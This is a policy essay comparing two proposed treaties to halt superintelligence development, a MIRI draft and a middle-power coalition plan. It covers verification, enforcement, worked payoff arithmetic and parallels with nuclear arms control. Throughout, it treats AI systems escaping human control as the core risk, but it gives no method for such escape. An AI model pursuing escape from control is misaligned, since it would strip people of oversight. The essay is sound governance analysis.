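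The treaty would also prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence or makes monitoring harder, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of chips. This ban is the hardest part to verify, since a scientist can work on an algorithm with a notebook and a few ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues propose interviews and whistleblower protections, which might catch a large secret project but could easily miss a small one.

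Enforcement would begin with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project directly. A state that leaves the NPT is free of its limits, but a government that left the MIRI coalition and resumed training would become a target of these measures. The right to leave would therefore be of little use to a government that still wanted to build superintelligence.

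### Who would have to be afraid?

Scher and colleagues write that governments could support a halt because they worry about war, unemployment or misuse, even if they do not believe that AI could escape control. That is right for some governments, but the country leading in AI would probably support a halt only if it feared that AI could escape control.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superpower values winning the race at 100, losing it to the other at 10 and a joint halt at 60. If it has a 70 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, so it prefers to race. If its chance is 30 percent, racing is worth 37, and it should accept a halt even if it thinks the technology is safe. Now suppose that whoever wins might lose control of the system, an outcome the superpower values at 0. Even with a 70 percent chance of winning, it should accept a halt once it puts the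 risk of losing control above about 18 percent.

The leader's threshold depends heavily on how bad loss of control would be, and it falls to about 8 percent if that outcome is valued at minus 100 instead of 0. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and they note that governments regulate nuclear plants strictly because of far smaller risks. Someone who agrees with them about the odds could still disagree about the treaty if they value an American victory more highly or doubt that China would keep its word.

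Based on these numbers, China should be the more willing partner, but in Geneva the Chinese suspected a trap. They may not have expected limits to bind both sides equally, or they may have worried that a halt would preserve the American lead in chips and existing models. The Los Angeles Times also quotes Daniel Remler, an American diplomat who was in Geneva, who doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it says. If he is right, China may hope to catch up, and may rate its chances higher than an outsider would guess.

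MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the talks to aim at a treaty or even at shared norms, since the two governments lack the trust for either. They would have technical experts compare ways of testing models instead. Exchanging methods could make the next model safer, but it would not stop a government from building one that no method could make safe, which is the danger the MIRI draft is meant to address.

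Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would also give up the American lead, delay useful technology, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian power. They also concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. The inspections would revive a problem from 1946, when Soviet officials saw the Baruch Plan's survey of uranium mines as a list of targets. Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites, so a register of them would reveal less than the survey would have. But smaller sites are easier to hide, and a government would be giving their locations to a coalition that reserved the right to disrupt them.

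### A treaty led by middle powers

The second proposal could begin without the superpowers' cooperation. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) addresses countries that are too weak to win the race to superintelligence. Someone could lose control of a superintelligence, or these countries could be caught in a war between the superpowers. If neither happens, the winner might be able to dominate everyone else. Amadori and colleagues use the term "Vassal's Wager" for allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins, keeps control of its AI and afterward respects its allies.

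They suggest a coalition instead, which would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The European Union and India together would just about meet both conditions. Until then, governments could sign without provoking anyone. After that, members would restrict exports of AI inputs to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. As an outsider's research crossed a series of agreed red lines, the members would move together from stricter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In the most extreme case, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense.

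The superpowers could join, and the plan depends on their eventually doing so. The hope is that staying outside would become a greater disadvantage as the coalition grew, until one superpower joined to avoid isolation and left the other to face everyone else.

Verification is harder than in the MIRI plan. Members could inspect each other, but until the United States and China joined, they would have to judge from outside whether an American or Chinese laboratory had crossed a red line. Their records of equipment sales, along with satellites, spies and defectors, might be enough to spot a huge data center, but the most important red lines concern what happens inside it, such as how much AI research has been automated. Leaving would be easy at first but harder as the coalition grew, because a former member would face the same trade restrictions as any other outsider.

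A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have leverage over chips. But all three have joined Pax Silica, as have India and the European Union, and the United States could retaliate by withholding technology or protection. Amadori and colleagues argue that acting together would spread the retaliation across members. Russia and China's refusal to recognize the restored UN sanctions on Iran is a reason to be cautious about automatic penalties. A member with American soldiers on its territory might also find a reason not to comply.

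The threat of force is even less convincing because the likely targets have large nuclear arsenals. Members may make it mainly to show how serious they consider the danger.

The proposal appeals to more governments than MIRI's because a government that doubts AI could escape control may still fear domination. But this fear helps the coalition only if the government fears domination by either superpower. Japan has much more reason to fear a victorious China than a victorious United States. If a Chinese victory were its main worry, it would do better to help the United States win, and its membership in Pax Silica can be read that way. Fear of one particular state therefore works against the middle-power plan. The most likely members are countries that trust neither superpower, or that fear the technology regardless of who builds it.

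### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The two treaty proposals borrow a good deal from nuclear arms control, including the monitoring of a scarce input. But the NPT let the five nuclear states keep their arsenals, so they gave up little by supporting it. If the danger is that a developer loses control of the most advanced system, it comes first from the leading companies, most of which are American, and keeping AI from Brazil or Saudi Arabia would not reduce it. The countries best able to enforce a limit would have to accept it first, and they have the most to lose from it.

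The developer's nationality also matters less when the danger is loss of control. American officials could tolerate Israel's bomb because they expected Israel to control it and not to use it against them. That reasoning fails for an AI system that nobody controls, which would be no safer if it came from a friendly country. A government that feared only loss of control would therefore have no reason to practice selective proliferation. Nationality still matters for misuse, because a hacking tool or an AI-guided weapon serves whoever holds it, and governments will continue to distinguish between friends and enemies. Since the same model may pose both dangers, officials can speak of AI risk in general while thinking mainly of one country's army or hackers.

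The nuclear comparison is weakest on whether the danger exists. By the time of the Baruch Plan, everyone knew what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, and governments argued about who should have such weapons, not whether they worked. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and experts disagree about what one would do. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the industry is also divided. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

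Visible events, such as China's test in 1964, have changed governments' minds about nuclear weapons. Mythos had a similar effect on a smaller scale. It found flaws in real software, which persuaded Washington and Beijing that AI could break into important computer systems. It did not show that a system could escape human control. A serious accident might show this and make a treaty much easier to negotiate, but Scher and colleagues expect that humanity could not recover from the first failure of a powerful enough system.
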